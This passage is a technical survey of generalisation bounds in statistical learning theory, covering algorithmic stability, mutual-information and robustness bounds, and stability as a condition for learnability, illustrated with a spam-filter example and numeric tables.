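Xu and Raginsky also apply their bound to the *Gibbs algorithm*, which picks a predictor at random from the mixture that the relative-entropy penalty produced, with probability equal to its share. At lambda = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the algorithm is differentially private with epsilon = 2/(lambda n) = 0.02, which limits the expected gap to 0.02. The limit from mutual information is weaker, at 0.1, because it comes from bounding the mutual information by the sum of the privacy limits of all 10,000 examples. A direct analysis that Xu and Raginsky cite gives a tighter limit of 1/(2 lambda n), or 0.005.

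Mutual information is most useful when an analyst uses the same data several times, for example to choose features and then train a filter. The information taken from the data at each stage adds up, and the total limits the final filter's generalisation gap. Later processing cannot add information about the data, so rounding a trained network's weights or adding noise to them cannot raise I(S;W). *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2015) reached a similar conclusion with a related measure of stability, which improves when the company adds noise to its training examples.

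Unlike uniform stability, I(S;W) depends on the unknown source of the data, so the company can only calculate it in special cases or limit it by design, such as by adding noise. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) replaces I(S;W) with the information that the predictor carries about each training example separately. This can be small even when I(S;W) is infinite. For example, the exact mean of 10,000 open rates contains almost no information about any one of them.

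## How tight stability bounds can be

In Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 theorem, the stability term is larger than the bound on the expected gap by a factor of order sqrt(n), so the theorem is vacuous when gamma is about 1/sqrt(n).

Values of gamma near 1/sqrt(n) are common. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that penalised learning and gradient descent on general convex losses reach their best expected loss at about this level, because a more stable algorithm fits the data too poorly. For example, the support vector machine with lambda = 0.01 has a gamma of 0.01 at n = 10,000, and its gap bound was 2.47.

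### Smaller blocks of data

In 2018 Feldman and Vondrák used a technique from differential privacy to reduce the stability term to order sqrt(gamma × ln(1/delta)). Their proof involves many independent training sets and a slightly random rule that tends to pick the one with the largest gap. The rule is designed so that no single example affects its choice much. The picked set then has a small expected gap, so large gaps must be rare.

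Their 2019 paper gives a simpler proof of the same bound. The proof splits the training emails into blocks of m emails and holds everything outside one block fixed, so the algorithm learns from only m examples. The 2002 argument then limits the difference between the true risk and the average loss on that block to order gamma × sqrt(m) + 1/sqrt(m). The training error is the average of the block losses, so the same limit applies to the gap between the true risk and the training error. The best block size is 1/gamma, which gives 2 × sqrt(gamma). Ignoring constants and the factor for delta, with gamma = 0.01 and n = 10,000, blocks of 100 emails give 0.2, while a single block of 10,000 gives 1.01.

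This is still well above gamma. Feldman and Vondrák removed most of this gap by shrinking the range of the loss. By McDiarmid's inequality, the loss at any fixed email usually stays within about gamma × sqrt(m) of its mean as the m examples in a block vary. They subtracted the mean and clamped the rare values outside that range. Averaging what remains over m emails gives an error of order gamma × sqrt(m)/sqrt(m), which is gamma. The subtracted mean still depends on the examples outside the block, so they repeated the procedure about log2(n) times. The resulting stability term is of order gamma × ln n × ln(n/delta).

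### Terms that hardly move together

In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) shortened the proof and showed where the 2002 argument is loose. For each training email i, they replaced that email with a fresh one, trained a predictor on the modified set, and subtracted its loss on email i from its true risk. Let g_i be the average of this difference over the fresh email. Because the predictor was not trained on email i, g_i averages to zero over the draw of email i. By stability, the mean of all the g_i is within 2 gamma of the generalisation gap.

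Each g_i splits into two parts. The first depends only on email i, so these parts are independent across emails and Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. They produce the sampling error that even a predictor fixed in advance would have. The second part, h_i, also depends on the rest of the training set, and replacing any one of the other emails changes it by at most 2 gamma.

With gamma = 0.01 and n = 10,000, stability allows each h_i a standard deviation as large as gamma × sqrt(n), or 1. The 2002 argument adds up the h_i as if they all rose and fell together, so their mean could also have a standard deviation of 1. But h_i averages to zero over email i, and h_j averages to zero over email j, so their product can have a non-zero average only through the effect of email j on h_i and of email i on h_j. Each effect is at most 2 gamma, so the average product is at most 4 gamma², or 0.0004.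 The mean of the 10,000 h_i therefore has a standard deviation of at most sqrt(1/10,000 + 0.0004), or 0.022.

That calculation covers the typical gap. To limit rare large gaps, Bousquet and colleagues bounded the average of the pth power of the gap for every p ≥ 2. If the pth root of that average is at most Q, the gap exceeds e × Q with probability at most exp(−p), and choosing p = ln(1/delta) makes that bound equal to delta. Their proof groups the examples into pairs, fours, eights and so on. Each of the log2(n) levels contributes a term of order gamma × p, so the stability term is of order gamma × ln n × ln(1/delta). They asked whether the factor ln n could be removed.

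### Removing the last logarithm

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed it in August 2026. They paired each training example with a spare from the same source and tossed a coin to decide which of the two to use. Once the pairs are fixed, the sum of the h_i depends only on n coin tosses. Its tail then depends on the average of a certain product. They showed that this average equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map from sequences of tosses to sequences of tosses. Given one fixed point, the expected number of others is below 2, however large n is, and this limits the total to a constant. The pth root of the average pth power of the gap is therefore at most

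33p × gamma + M × sqrt(2p/n).

With probability at least 1 − delta, the gap is then of order gamma × ln(1/delta) + M × sqrt(ln(1/delta)/n).

In November the same two mathematicians reached this result by another route in *Algorithmic Stability I*, which also gives a sharp bound for p = 2. The square root of the average squared gap is at most

2 gamma + sqrt(4 gamma² + V/n),

where V is the average variance of the loss on a new email, at most 1/4 for losses between 0 and 1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds this quantity divided by sqrt(delta) with probability at most delta.

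### The bounds in numbers

The table compares the margins for gamma = 1/sqrt(n), M = 1 and delta = 0.05. The 2019 and August 2026 columns use p = ln(1/delta), and the last column uses the squared gap.

| n | 2002 | 2019 (Bousquet and colleagues) | August 2026 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.47 | 39 | 2.75 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.45 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 0.018 |
| 100,000,000 | 2.45 | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.0018 |

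The August 2026 margin drops below 1 at about 76,000 emails, but its constants are large, so with fewer than about 12,000 examples it is worse than the 2002 margin for every gamma. For the mean of 10,000 open rates, where gamma is 0.0001, the 2002 margin is 0.037 and the 2026 margin is 0.093.

At delta = 0.05, the plain bound on the squared gap is the tightest in the table. But it grows like 1/sqrt(delta) as delta shrinks, while the August 2026 bound grows only like ln(1/delta). If a company with 100 million emails tries a million settings of its algorithm and gives each a millionth of the total failure probability, the squared-gap margin rises to 1.8, while the August 2026 margin is 0.15. With gamma = 1/sqrt(n), the August 2026 bound is tighter when delta is below about one in 60,000.

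The squared-gap bound changes the earlier comparison of support vector machines, with n = 10,000.

| Lambda | Training emails mislabelled | Training margin loss | 2002 gap bound | Squared-gap bound | New bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.728 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.751 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.094 | 0.026 | 0.226 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.192 | 0.258 | 0.033 | 0.225 |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0 | 0.627 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
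| 0.01 | 0% | 0 | 2.470 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

Under the 2002 theorem, a filter that was wrong on a fifth of all mail had the lowest bound. Now the filter with lambda = 0.04, which labels every email correctly, has it. If the company splits delta among the five values of lambda, this filter's bound rises to 0.12 but is still the lowest.

One pass of stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 has a gamma of 0.02, which gives a 2002 margin of 4.9. The squared-gap margin, which applies to the gap averaged over the algorithm's random draws, is 0.36.

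### Lower bounds

*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) gave the first useful lower bound for uniformly stable algorithms by constructing one with a provably large generalisation gap. Its inputs come in pairs of opposites, and there are so many pairs that a training set rarely includes both members of one. The algorithm makes the same prediction for both members of a pair, shifted slightly towards whichever member is in the training set. This shift lowers the loss on the training input and raises it equally on the opposite one, so the true risk stays the same while the training error falls by order gamma.

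Half of the pairs also have twice the loss of the others. Some samples contain more low-loss inputs than expected, which lowers the training error by a further amount of order M/sqrt(n). The gap is at least gamma/4 + M/(32 × sqrt(n)) with probability at least 3/64. For gamma = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this lower bound is 0.0028. The squared-gap bound at the same probability is 0.19, about 67 times as large, so there is room to improve the constants.

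Liu and Lu left open how the gap must grow as delta shrinks. Bousquet and colleagues had shown that the factor ln(1/delta) is unavoidable in their inequality for sums of g_i, but their example used functions whose range grows with n, and no algorithm with a bounded loss could produce such functions.

Their example shows the difficulty when it is turned into a learning algorithm. Suppose each email has a feature that is +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and let T be the feature's sum over the training emails. The algorithm lowers the loss of every email by gamma × T × its feature. This reduction averages zero on new emails and gamma × T²/n on the training emails. With probability around exp(−p), T is as large as sqrt(np), and the gap is about gamma × p. But the loss at a single email then moves by gamma × sqrt(np). With gamma = 1/sqrt(n), this is sqrt(p), which exceeds the whole range of the loss once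 p exceeds 1, so capping the loss destroys the effect.

Dewasurendra (August 2026) solved this in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* by using an enormous number of coin-toss features instead of one. The algorithm ignores a feature until nearly five eighths of the training emails have it, which is extremely unlikely for any particular feature. After that, the feature's weight rises by at most gamma for each further email that has it, up to a cap of order gamma × p. This lowers the loss on emails with the feature and raises it on emails without it. The true risk doesn't change, because half of all new emails have the feature, but the training error falls by order gamma × p, because five eighths of the training emails have it.

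The loss depends on the largest weights rather than their sum, so it stays within its range and the algorithm stays gamma-stable however many features there are. The construction has just enough features for one of them to cross the threshold with probability of order exp(−p/2). Because this is much larger than exp(−p), the same sample can also have an ordinary sampling error of order M × sqrt(p/n), and both occur together with probability at least exp(−p). For n = 10,000, the construction requires about 10^136 features. To cover all values of delta in a single problem, Dewasurendra included several groups of features, each with a cap four times that of the previous group.

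*Algorithmic Stability I* has a similar construction that covers every n and every p of at least 1. Together with the upper bounds, these results settle the worst case. Among gamma-stable algorithms with losses between 0 and M, the largest gap that can occur with probability delta is of order

gamma × ln(1/delta) + M × sqrt(ln(1/delta)/n),

or M if that is smaller.

### Excess risk of order 1/n

Even a perfectly stable algorithm has a gap of order 1/sqrt(n) between training error and true risk, because the training error is a random average. The *excess risk*, the predictor's true risk minus the lowest true risk in its class, can be much smaller. Suppose the company predicts the open rate of its next newsletter using the mean of 10,000 recorded rates, under squared loss. The excess risk is then the squared distance between the sample mean and the true mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, that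 distance is at most 0.0136 with probability at least 0.95, so the excess risk is at most about 0.00018.

The excess risk is small because sampling error affects the returned predictor and the best one in similar ways, so most of it cancels when they are compared. Suppose the loss has slope at most L, and the true risk rises by at least (mu/2) × d² at distance d from the best weights. If the returned weights are at distance d, the two predictors' losses on any email differ by at most L × d, so the variance of the difference is at most L²d², which is at most (2L²/mu) × the excess risk. Averaged over n emails, the difference fluctuates by about sqrt((2L²/mu) × excess risk/n). If the excess risk is no larger than this fluctuation, it is at most 2L²/(mu × n).

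That argument treats the returned predictor as if it did not depend on the sample, and stability has to cover the dependence. In 2021 Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy combined the two ideas for strongly convex losses and obtained an excess risk of order L² × ln n × ln(1/delta)/(mu × n). *Algorithmic Stability I* removes the ln n and gives an explicit bound for exact minimisers of the training error,

1,310 × L² × (2 + ln(1/delta))/(mu × n).

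For the mean of the open rates, L and mu are both 2, and the formula gives 1.3 at n = 10,000, which is useless. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The minimiser's training error is at most that of the best predictor, so its average excess risk is at most the average gap, which is at most gamma. For the mean under squared loss, gamma is 2/n. Because the excess risk is never negative, it exceeds gamma/delta with probability at most delta, and gamma/delta is 0.004 at n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05. The explicit formula is better for very small delta. With a million newsletters and a delta of one in a million, it gives 0.041, while gamma/delta is 2.

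Both arguments need curvature in the loss. When the loss is convex but has flat directions, the company can add a penalty. Feldman and Vondrák showed that a penalty whose strength is of order ln(n)/sqrt(n) gives excess risk of order ln(n/delta)/sqrt(n) with high probability, confirming a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

Rates faster than 1/n require low-noise data. The mean has an average excess risk of V/n, where V here is the variance of the open rates. If V is of order 1/n, the excess risk is of order 1/n². *Algorithmic Stability I* proves such a rate for a wider family of low-noise problems and shows that it cannot hold for all strongly convex losses.

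### What a sharper guarantee must use

Any theorem that uses only gamma, M, n and delta must also hold for the algorithm with 10^136 features, so it must include a term of order gamma × ln(1/delta). Dewasurendra concludes that a better guarantee for a particular algorithm needs more information, such as the curvature of the loss, the algorithm's own randomness, limits on its features, or its stability on the data it is likely to be given.

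The bound can also be tighter when the loss has low variance. In *Algorithmic Stability I*, the sampling term depends on this variance instead of on M, apart from a remainder of order M/n. A filter that is almost always right has a loss that hardly varies. If its true risk and its gamma are both of order 1/n, the whole bound on the gap is also of order 1/n.

Stability on likely training sets is harder to get than gamma because it depends on the unknown source of the emails. The company would have to estimate it from the same sample or assume something about the source.

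## Whether learning requires stability

Uniform stability guarantees a small gap, but many algorithms that learn well do not have it. For example, suppose a class contains only two filters, "flag everything" and "flag nothing". Choosing the one with the lower training error amounts to a majority vote of the training labels. The uniform convergence margin is only 0.015 at n = 10,000, yet beta is 1, because removing one email from a training set with 5,000 of each kind can change which filter is chosen. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) point out in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* that minimising training error over a finite class is never uniformly stable unless the algorithm always returns the same predictor.

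Such training sets can be extremely rare. If 45% of mail is spam, fewer than one training set in 10^21 comes that close to a tie. Learning might therefore require only a weaker kind of stability, which need not hold on training sets that hardly ever occur.

### Weaker kinds of stability

The following four notions of stability average over training sets instead of using the worst one. They differ in where they measure the effect of removing an example.

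- *Hypothesis stability* is the average size of the change in loss at a new email.
- *Error stability* is the average size of the change in true risk, so a higher loss on some new emails can cancel a lower loss on others.
- *Leave-one-out stability* is the average size of the change in loss at the removed email itself.
- *On-average stability* is also measured at the removed email, but increases and decreases cancel.

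Uniform stability implies all four. Hypothesis stability implies error stability, and leave-one-out stability implies on-average stability.

Nearest-neighbour rules can be stable even though their class has infinite VC dimension. Removing a training email can change a new email's label only if the removed email was one of the k nearest. This has probability k/n, so hypothesis stability is at most k/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff also cite a bound by Devroye and Wagner, (4/n) × sqrt(k/(2π)), which is smaller for large k. For k = 101 and n = 10,000, the two bounds are 0.010 and 0.0016.

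The table gives the exact values when the labels are coin tosses, so nothing can be learned and the true risk is always 1/2.

| Kind of stability | k = 1 | k = 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 |
| Hypothesis | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |
| Error | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| On-average | 0.5 | 0.04 |

With k = 1, every training email is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule always labels it correctly. After the company removes the email, the rule mislabels it half the time. With k = 101, removing the email changes its predicted label only if the other 100 votes split evenly, which has probability 0.08, and the replacement vote differs from the email's own, which has probability 1/2. The leave-one-out values are therefore 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.04 for k = 101. They equal the generalisation gaps, because the training errors are 0 and 0.46 and the test error is 0.5 in both cases.

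Hypothesis stability does not capture this effect because a new email does not vote on its own label. It bounds the difference between the true risk and the leave-one-out error, not the generalisation gap. It also gives a better bound when k is small, which Bousquet and Elisseeff call counter-intuitive because a vote among many neighbours should be less affected by noise.

Leave-one-out stability has the opposite weakness, because a learning rule can satisfy it without generalising. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2003), in *Statistical Learning*, give an example of a rule whose answer at the removed point never changes. Suppose all mail is spam and no email occurs twice. A filter flags only its training emails when their number is even, and every email except those when it is odd. With 10,000 training emails, removing one reverses the filter's label on every email except the removed one.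 Leave-one-out stability is therefore perfect, but with all 10,000 the training error is 0 and the true risk is 1.

This example also contradicts a secondary theorem in Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 paper, which bounded the gap using leave-one-out stability alone. Mukherjee and colleagues found the mistake in that theorem's proof. The mistake does not affect the paper's theorem for uniform stability.

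### Error stability and the leave-one-out error

Practitioners often use the leave-one-out error to estimate true risk, but before the 1990s theorists could justify this mainly for nearest-neighbour rules and similar methods. Kearns and Ron wanted a "sanity check", a proof that for a much wider range of algorithms the leave-one-out error is not much worse than the training error as an estimate. For any algorithm that minimises training error over a class of VC dimension d, they showed that the leave-one-out error differs from the true risk by at most

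(8/delta) × sqrt((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n)

with probability at least 1 − delta.

The proof uses two facts about these algorithms. First, they have error stability, because uniform convergence keeps the true risk close to the best in the class both with and without the removed example. Second, their leave-one-out error is never below their training error. Suppose the filter trained on all the emails gets email i wrong, but the filter trained without it gets it right. The second filter makes no more mistakes than the first on the other emails, so it would have a lower error on the full set. This is impossible because the first filter minimises that error.

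For the filter that weighs links against capital letters, with d = 3, the bound is 11.2 at n = 10,000 and drops below 1 only at about 1.8 million emails. Much of the looseness comes from the factor 1/delta, since the usual bound for training error depends on 1/delta only logarithmically. The majority vote shows that some such factor is unavoidable. If half of all mail is spam, a sample of 10,000 splits exactly evenly with probability 0.008. Leaving out any email then puts its label in the minority among the rest, so the vote gets every left-out email wrong and the leave-one-out error is 1, while the true risk is 1/2.

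Kearns and Ron also proved that error stability is necessary for the leave-one-out error to be accurate, but not sufficient. For example, suppose half of all mail is spam, and a rule flags everything if its training set contains an odd number of spam emails and nothing otherwise. Its true risk is always 1/2, so it is perfectly error stable. But its leave-one-out error is 1 when the number of spam emails is odd and 0 when it is even.

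### Allowing rare exceptions

Kutin and Niyogi kept the 2002 theorem's conclusion that the probability of a large gap falls exponentially with n, but let stability fail on a tiny fraction of training sets. McDiarmid's inequality does not allow such exceptions, so they used an extension of it that does.

At first they still required the loss to change little at every possible point. Even this excludes some sensible algorithms. Suppose each email has a score between 0 and 1, and spam always scores higher than legitimate mail. An algorithm puts its cutoff between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score, at a point that depends on the average of all the scores. Replacing any training email moves the cutoff slightly, and any email that scores between the old and new cutoffs gets a different label. The largest change in loss is therefore 1 for practically every training set, although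 hardly any mail is affected.

Their solution, *training stability*, measures changes only on the training examples. When one example is replaced, the loss at the replaced example and the average loss on the shared examples may each change by at most lambda/n, except with a probability that falls exponentially with n. If lambda and M are both 1, the margin at delta = 0.05 is 1.59 for 10,000 emails and falls below 1 at about 25,000. They also proved that minimising training error has this kind of stability for every source on which some predictor in the class makes no errors if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

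### Minimising training error

An algorithm is *consistent* if its true risk approaches the lowest in its class as n grows, at a rate that holds for every source of data. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that minimising training error is consistent if and only if its leave-one-out stability parameter goes to zero for every source. The core of the proof is short when a predictor with the lowest training error exists.

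Removing an email from the training set can never lower the minimiser's loss on it, as in Kearns and Ron's argument. Leave-one-out stability is therefore the average true risk after training on n − 1 examples, minus the average training error on n examples. The best predictor's true risk lies between these two averages, because no predictor has a lower true risk and the minimiser has the lowest training error. If the difference goes to zero, the average true risk approaches the best predictor's.

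Conversely, a classical theorem states that minimising training error is consistent only if uniform convergence holds. Uniform convergence makes the difference between the two averages go to zero. When half of all mail is spam, the majority vote has a leave-one-out stability of 0.004 at n = 10,000, even though its uniform stability is 1.

For other algorithms, leave-one-out stability is not enough, as the odd-and-even filter showed. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that the gap between the true risk and the training error still vanishes if each of them also changes little when one example is removed.

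The theorem gives a new description of the algorithms that work, but adds no learnable problems to those that uniform convergence already covers.

### Learning without uniform convergence

In classification, a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* showed that a problem can be learnable without uniform convergence in what Vladimir Vapnik called the general learning setting, where the loss can be any bounded function of a predictor and an example. This setting includes problems without labels, such as clustering and estimating a probability distribution.

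The counterexample is the problem of finding the centre of a cloud of points when some coordinates are missing. Suppose a company wants one list of answers typical of its subscribers, and each subscriber answers a random half of a long questionnaire. The loss is the distance between the company's list and a subscriber's answers, counting only the questions that subscriber answered. The list must have norm at most 1. The loss is convex and its slope is at most 1.

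Suppose every answer is 0, but the company does not know this. With 10 subscribers and 1,024 questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one question was answered by nobody. A list with a 1 for that question and 0 everywhere else has a training error of 0. But a new subscriber answers that question with probability 1/2, and the loss is then 1, so the list's true risk is 1/2. For 10,000 subscribers the same argument needs about 10^3,010 questions, and with an infinite questionnaire it holds for every sample size.

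The list of zeros also has no training error, so an algorithm might return it by luck. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ruled this out by adding a tiny term to the loss that pulls every answer towards 1. Only one list then has the lowest training error, and its true risk is at least 1/2 however many subscribers there are, compared with 0.01 for the list of zeros.

The squared-norm penalty solves the original problem because it is strongly convex, which makes the algorithm stable for any number of questions. With n = 10,000, delta = 0.05 and lambda = 0.09, the true risk is within 0.18 of the lowest possible, whatever the subscribers answer.

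Uniform convergence still fails, because the list with a 1 for the unanswered question has a gap of 1/2 with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore does not work by restricting the company to a small class of lists. A fixed limit on the norm cannot replace the penalty, which works for two sources that need different limits. If every answer is 0, the limit must shrink to 0 to exclude the bad lists. If every subscriber answers 1 to the first question and 0 to the others, the limit must be 1.

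### Stability as the condition for learnability

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem is learnable if and only if some learning rule for it is stable and nearly minimises training error. They measure stability by replacing one training example and averaging the change in loss over the n possible positions.

Such a rule learns because its average excess risk is at most its stability plus the average gap between its training error and the lowest possible training error.

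For the converse, any rule that learns can be made stable by ignoring most of its data. Given 10,000 emails, the new rule trains on only the first 100. Replacing any of the other 9,900 changes nothing, so the change averaged over all 10,000 emails is at most 0.01. The unused emails also act as a test set, which keeps the gap small. The new rule still learns, but more slowly because it trains on fewer emails.

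It remains to show that the new rule nearly minimises training error. Suppose we train the original rule on ten emails drawn at random from the 10,000. The original rule learns from every source, including the training set itself, so its predictor should come close to the lowest training error. The ten emails are also a sample from the real source, so the same predictor should come close to the lowest true risk. The lowest training error and the lowest true risk must therefore be close. A rule with a small gap and nearly the lowest true risk then has nearly the lowest training error too.

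If the algorithm may use randomness, even uniform stability is necessary in this sense. For example, any rule can be trained on 100 emails picked at random from the 10,000. A replaced email is among those 100 with probability 0.01, so gamma is at most 0.01 for losses between 0 and 1, even for the majority vote.

*On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) contrasts this theorem with the one for classification, where every algorithm that minimises training error is stable if the problem is learnable. In the general setting, the theorem guarantees only that a stable rule exists, and some algorithms that minimise training error may not be stable.

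Some learning rules succeed without being stable. Suppose a rule must choose a finite set of numbers and loses 1 whenever the next number drawn is in the set. The best choice is the empty set. One rule returns its training numbers, or the empty set if two of them are equal. If the numbers come from a continuous distribution between 0 and 1, a new one almost never matches an old one, so the true risk is 0, but the training error is 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that this rule learns from every source, although it is unstable and does not come close to minimising training error.

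Stricter definitions of stability exclude some learnable problems. *Global stability* requires an algorithm to return exactly the same predictor on a substantial fraction of training sets. *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners* (2025) explains that, when some predictor in the class fits the data perfectly, only classes that can also be learned one example at a time, with a limited number of mistakes, allow this. Cutoffs on a score between 0 and 1 do not form such a class, although their VC dimension is 1. Without a perfect predictor, only finite classes qualify. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) shows that stable learning also requires a stronger condition on the class than learning does when an algorithm sees only positive examples, such as spam without legitimate mail, and must return a predictor from its class.

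### What the equivalence leaves out

The theorem explains why a penalty can make a problem learnable when the class is too rich for uniform convergence. It also narrows the search for an algorithm to rules that nearly minimise training error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a single algorithm that learns every learnable problem. It searches all randomised learning rules for the one with the smallest sum of instability and excess training error, which no computer could do in practice.

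But the equivalence holds in the limit of infinitely many examples and gives little idea of how many a company needs. Suppose a rule's average true risk exceeds the best by 1/sqrt(n), so that 100 emails are enough to come within 0.1. The theorem then guarantees a stable rule whose average training error is within 3/n^(1/8) + 8/sqrt(n) of the lowest. At n = 10,000 this bound is 1.03, which is vacuous. It falls to 0.1 only at about 660 billion emails, because the proof relies on how well the original rule does with n^(1/4) examples.

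The theorem is also about averages. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem in which minimising training error is consistent and on-average stable, but with probability of order 1/sqrt(n) it returns a predictor whose excess risk is 1. A company can make such failures much rarer by training on several separate batches and using another batch to choose among the results, but each training run then has fewer examples.

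A weak form of robustness to small changes in the input is also necessary and sufficient for the generalisation gap to vanish, so stability is not the only such property.

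## Bounds from robustness to small changes in the input

A robustness bound compares one predictor's losses on two slightly different emails, whereas a stability bound compares two predictors, trained on slightly different data, on the same test email. If a filter's loss on a new email is always close to its loss on similar training emails, its training error should be a good guide to its true risk. Xu and Mannor (2010) turned this idea into a theorem in *Robustness and Generalization*.

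An algorithm can be robust or stable without being both. Choosing between "flag everything" and "flag nothing" by majority vote is not stable, since its beta is 1, but it is robust because each filter treats all emails the same. The lasso, which amounts to regression that guards against the worst small errors in its inputs, is also robust but not stable, as Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*.

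An algorithm can also be stable without being robust. Suppose it picks one of its 10,000 training emails at random and uses it to choose among a million filters that label emails by coin toss. Replacing one training email can change the choice only if that email was picked, which has probability 1/10,000, so gamma is at most 0.0001. But the chosen filter may give different labels to two emails that differ by a comma.

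### Cutting the data space into cells

Xu and Mannor cut the space of all possible examples, each an input with its label, into K cells. An algorithm is *(K, epsilon)-robust* if, for every training set S, every training example s and every possible example z in the same cell as s,

|loss of A(S) at s − loss of A(S) at z| ≤ epsilon.

The company must fix the cells before it sees the data, but epsilon can depend on the training set.

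The definition doesn't require the examples in a cell to resemble each other. If an algorithm always returns the same coin-tossing filter, two cells are enough, one for the examples the filter gets right and one for those it gets wrong, and epsilon is 0. If the algorithm adapts to its data, nobody knows such cells in advance, so in practice each cell holds similar inputs with the same label.

Several familiar methods are robust in this sense. A rule that divides the inputs into regions and gives each region the majority label of its training emails has an epsilon of 0, because its loss is constant for each region and label. A neural network has a finite epsilon if the weights entering each unit are bounded. This epsilon doesn't depend on the number of units, but it can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

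### Deriving the bound

The true risk is a weighted average of the cells' average losses, where each cell's weight is the probability that a new example falls in it. Replacing these probabilities with the fraction of training examples in each cell changes the result by at most M times the sum of the absolute differences between the fractions and the probabilities. The new weighted average is within epsilon of the training error, because each training example's loss is within epsilon of every loss in its cell, and so of the cell's average.

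The shares depend on the sample but not on the algorithm, which is why the proof works for a predictor chosen with the same data. To limit the total difference between shares and probabilities, take the cells that received more than their expected share. Their combined excess is exactly half the total difference, since the other cells fall short by the same amount. For any collection of cells named in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an excess of t/2 or more to exp(−nt²/2). There are 2^K possible collections, so the chance that the total difference reaches t is at most 2^K × exp(−nt²/2). Setting this equal to delta gives, with probability at least 1 − delta,

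R ≤ R_emp + epsilon + M × sqrt((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/delta))/n).

The last term is twice as large as it needs to be. Losses lie between 0 and M, so either the excess or the shortfall can raise the gap, but not both. When M = 1, halving the term gives exactly the margin for a finite class of 2^K predictors. A robustness bound therefore still includes a term for the size of a class, which consists of all ways to assign a loss of 0 or 1 to each cell. The sizes below use Xu and Mannor's version.

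### A worked example

Suppose a company describes each email by two features between 0 and 1, so that inputs lie in the unit square. It cuts the square into 100 cells of side 0.1 and separates the two labels, which makes K = 200. If the loss changes by at most 0.05 within a cell, the bound on the gap is

0.05 + sqrt((277 + 6)/10,000), or about 0.22.

Smaller cells reduce epsilon but increase K. The table assumes that the loss changes by at most half the largest change in any feature, so epsilon is half the side length of a cell.

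| Side of cell | Epsilon | K, two features | Gap bound | K, ten features | Gap bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 800 | 0.36 | 20 trillion | 53,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.22 | 20 billion | 1,665 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.19 | 20 million | 52 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.29 | 2,048 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.53 |

With ten features and cells of side 0.1, it would take about 28 billion emails for the last term to fall below 1. The lowest bound, 0.53, comes from using no grid, and almost all of it is the assumed limit of 0.5 on how much the loss can vary anywhere. If the cells shrink at the best rate as the number of emails grows, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many emails with two features and about 4,000 times as many with ten.

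In this table epsilon is known before training, so the company can use the best row without adding a correction to the bound. If epsilon depends on the trained filter, Xu and Mannor account for the choice of row by adding 2 ln(K(K+1)) under the square root. For K = 200 this raises the last term only from 0.168 to 0.174.

Unlike the 2002 stability theorem, the bound can be useful for classifiers that output only a label. The diagonal of a cell is just under 0.142, so if every training email is more than 0.142 from the filter's boundary, the filter gives the same label to every point in each cell that contains a training email. Epsilon is then 0 even for the 0–1 loss, and the gap bound is 0.168.

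Robustness also covers support vector machines with an unpenalised constant, the case that Bousquet and Elisseeff left open. The constant cancels when the proof compares the scores of two emails. For a machine that uses the two features directly, with lambda = 1 and cells of side 0.1, the robustness bound is 0.31. For the same machine without the constant, the stability bound is 0.061, so stability gives a much tighter bound where it applies.

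Xu and Mannor also extended their theorem from independent examples to examples from a Markov chain that quickly forgets its past. They didn't manage to extend it to cells that depend on the training set, which nearest-neighbour rules would need.

### Allowing exceptions

A filter rarely keeps its distance from every training email. *Pseudo-robustness* requires the condition on losses to hold for only n̂ of the n training examples. Each exception can add as much as M/n to the gap, so the bound becomes

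(n̂/n) × epsilon + M × (n − n̂)/n + M × sqrt((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/delta))/n).

If 300 of the 10,000 emails are too close to the filter's boundary, the bound on the gap rises from 0.168 to 0.198. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses the same method for inputs that can be arbitrarily large. A finite grid can cover only a bounded region, so the few training inputs outside it count as exceptions.

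### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor suspected that the dependence on K could be reduced. An improvement announced in 2017 turned out to be wrong, and a later result showed that the total difference between shares and probabilities really does grow like sqrt(K) for some sources. Kawaguchi and colleagues avoided this obstacle by letting the bound depend on where the training examples actually fell. If they occupy T of the K cells, the gap is at most

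epsilon + M × ((1 + sqrt(2)) × sqrt(T ln(2K/delta)/n) + 2T ln(2K/delta)/n),

where M can now be the largest loss of the returned predictor, not of every predictor in the class.

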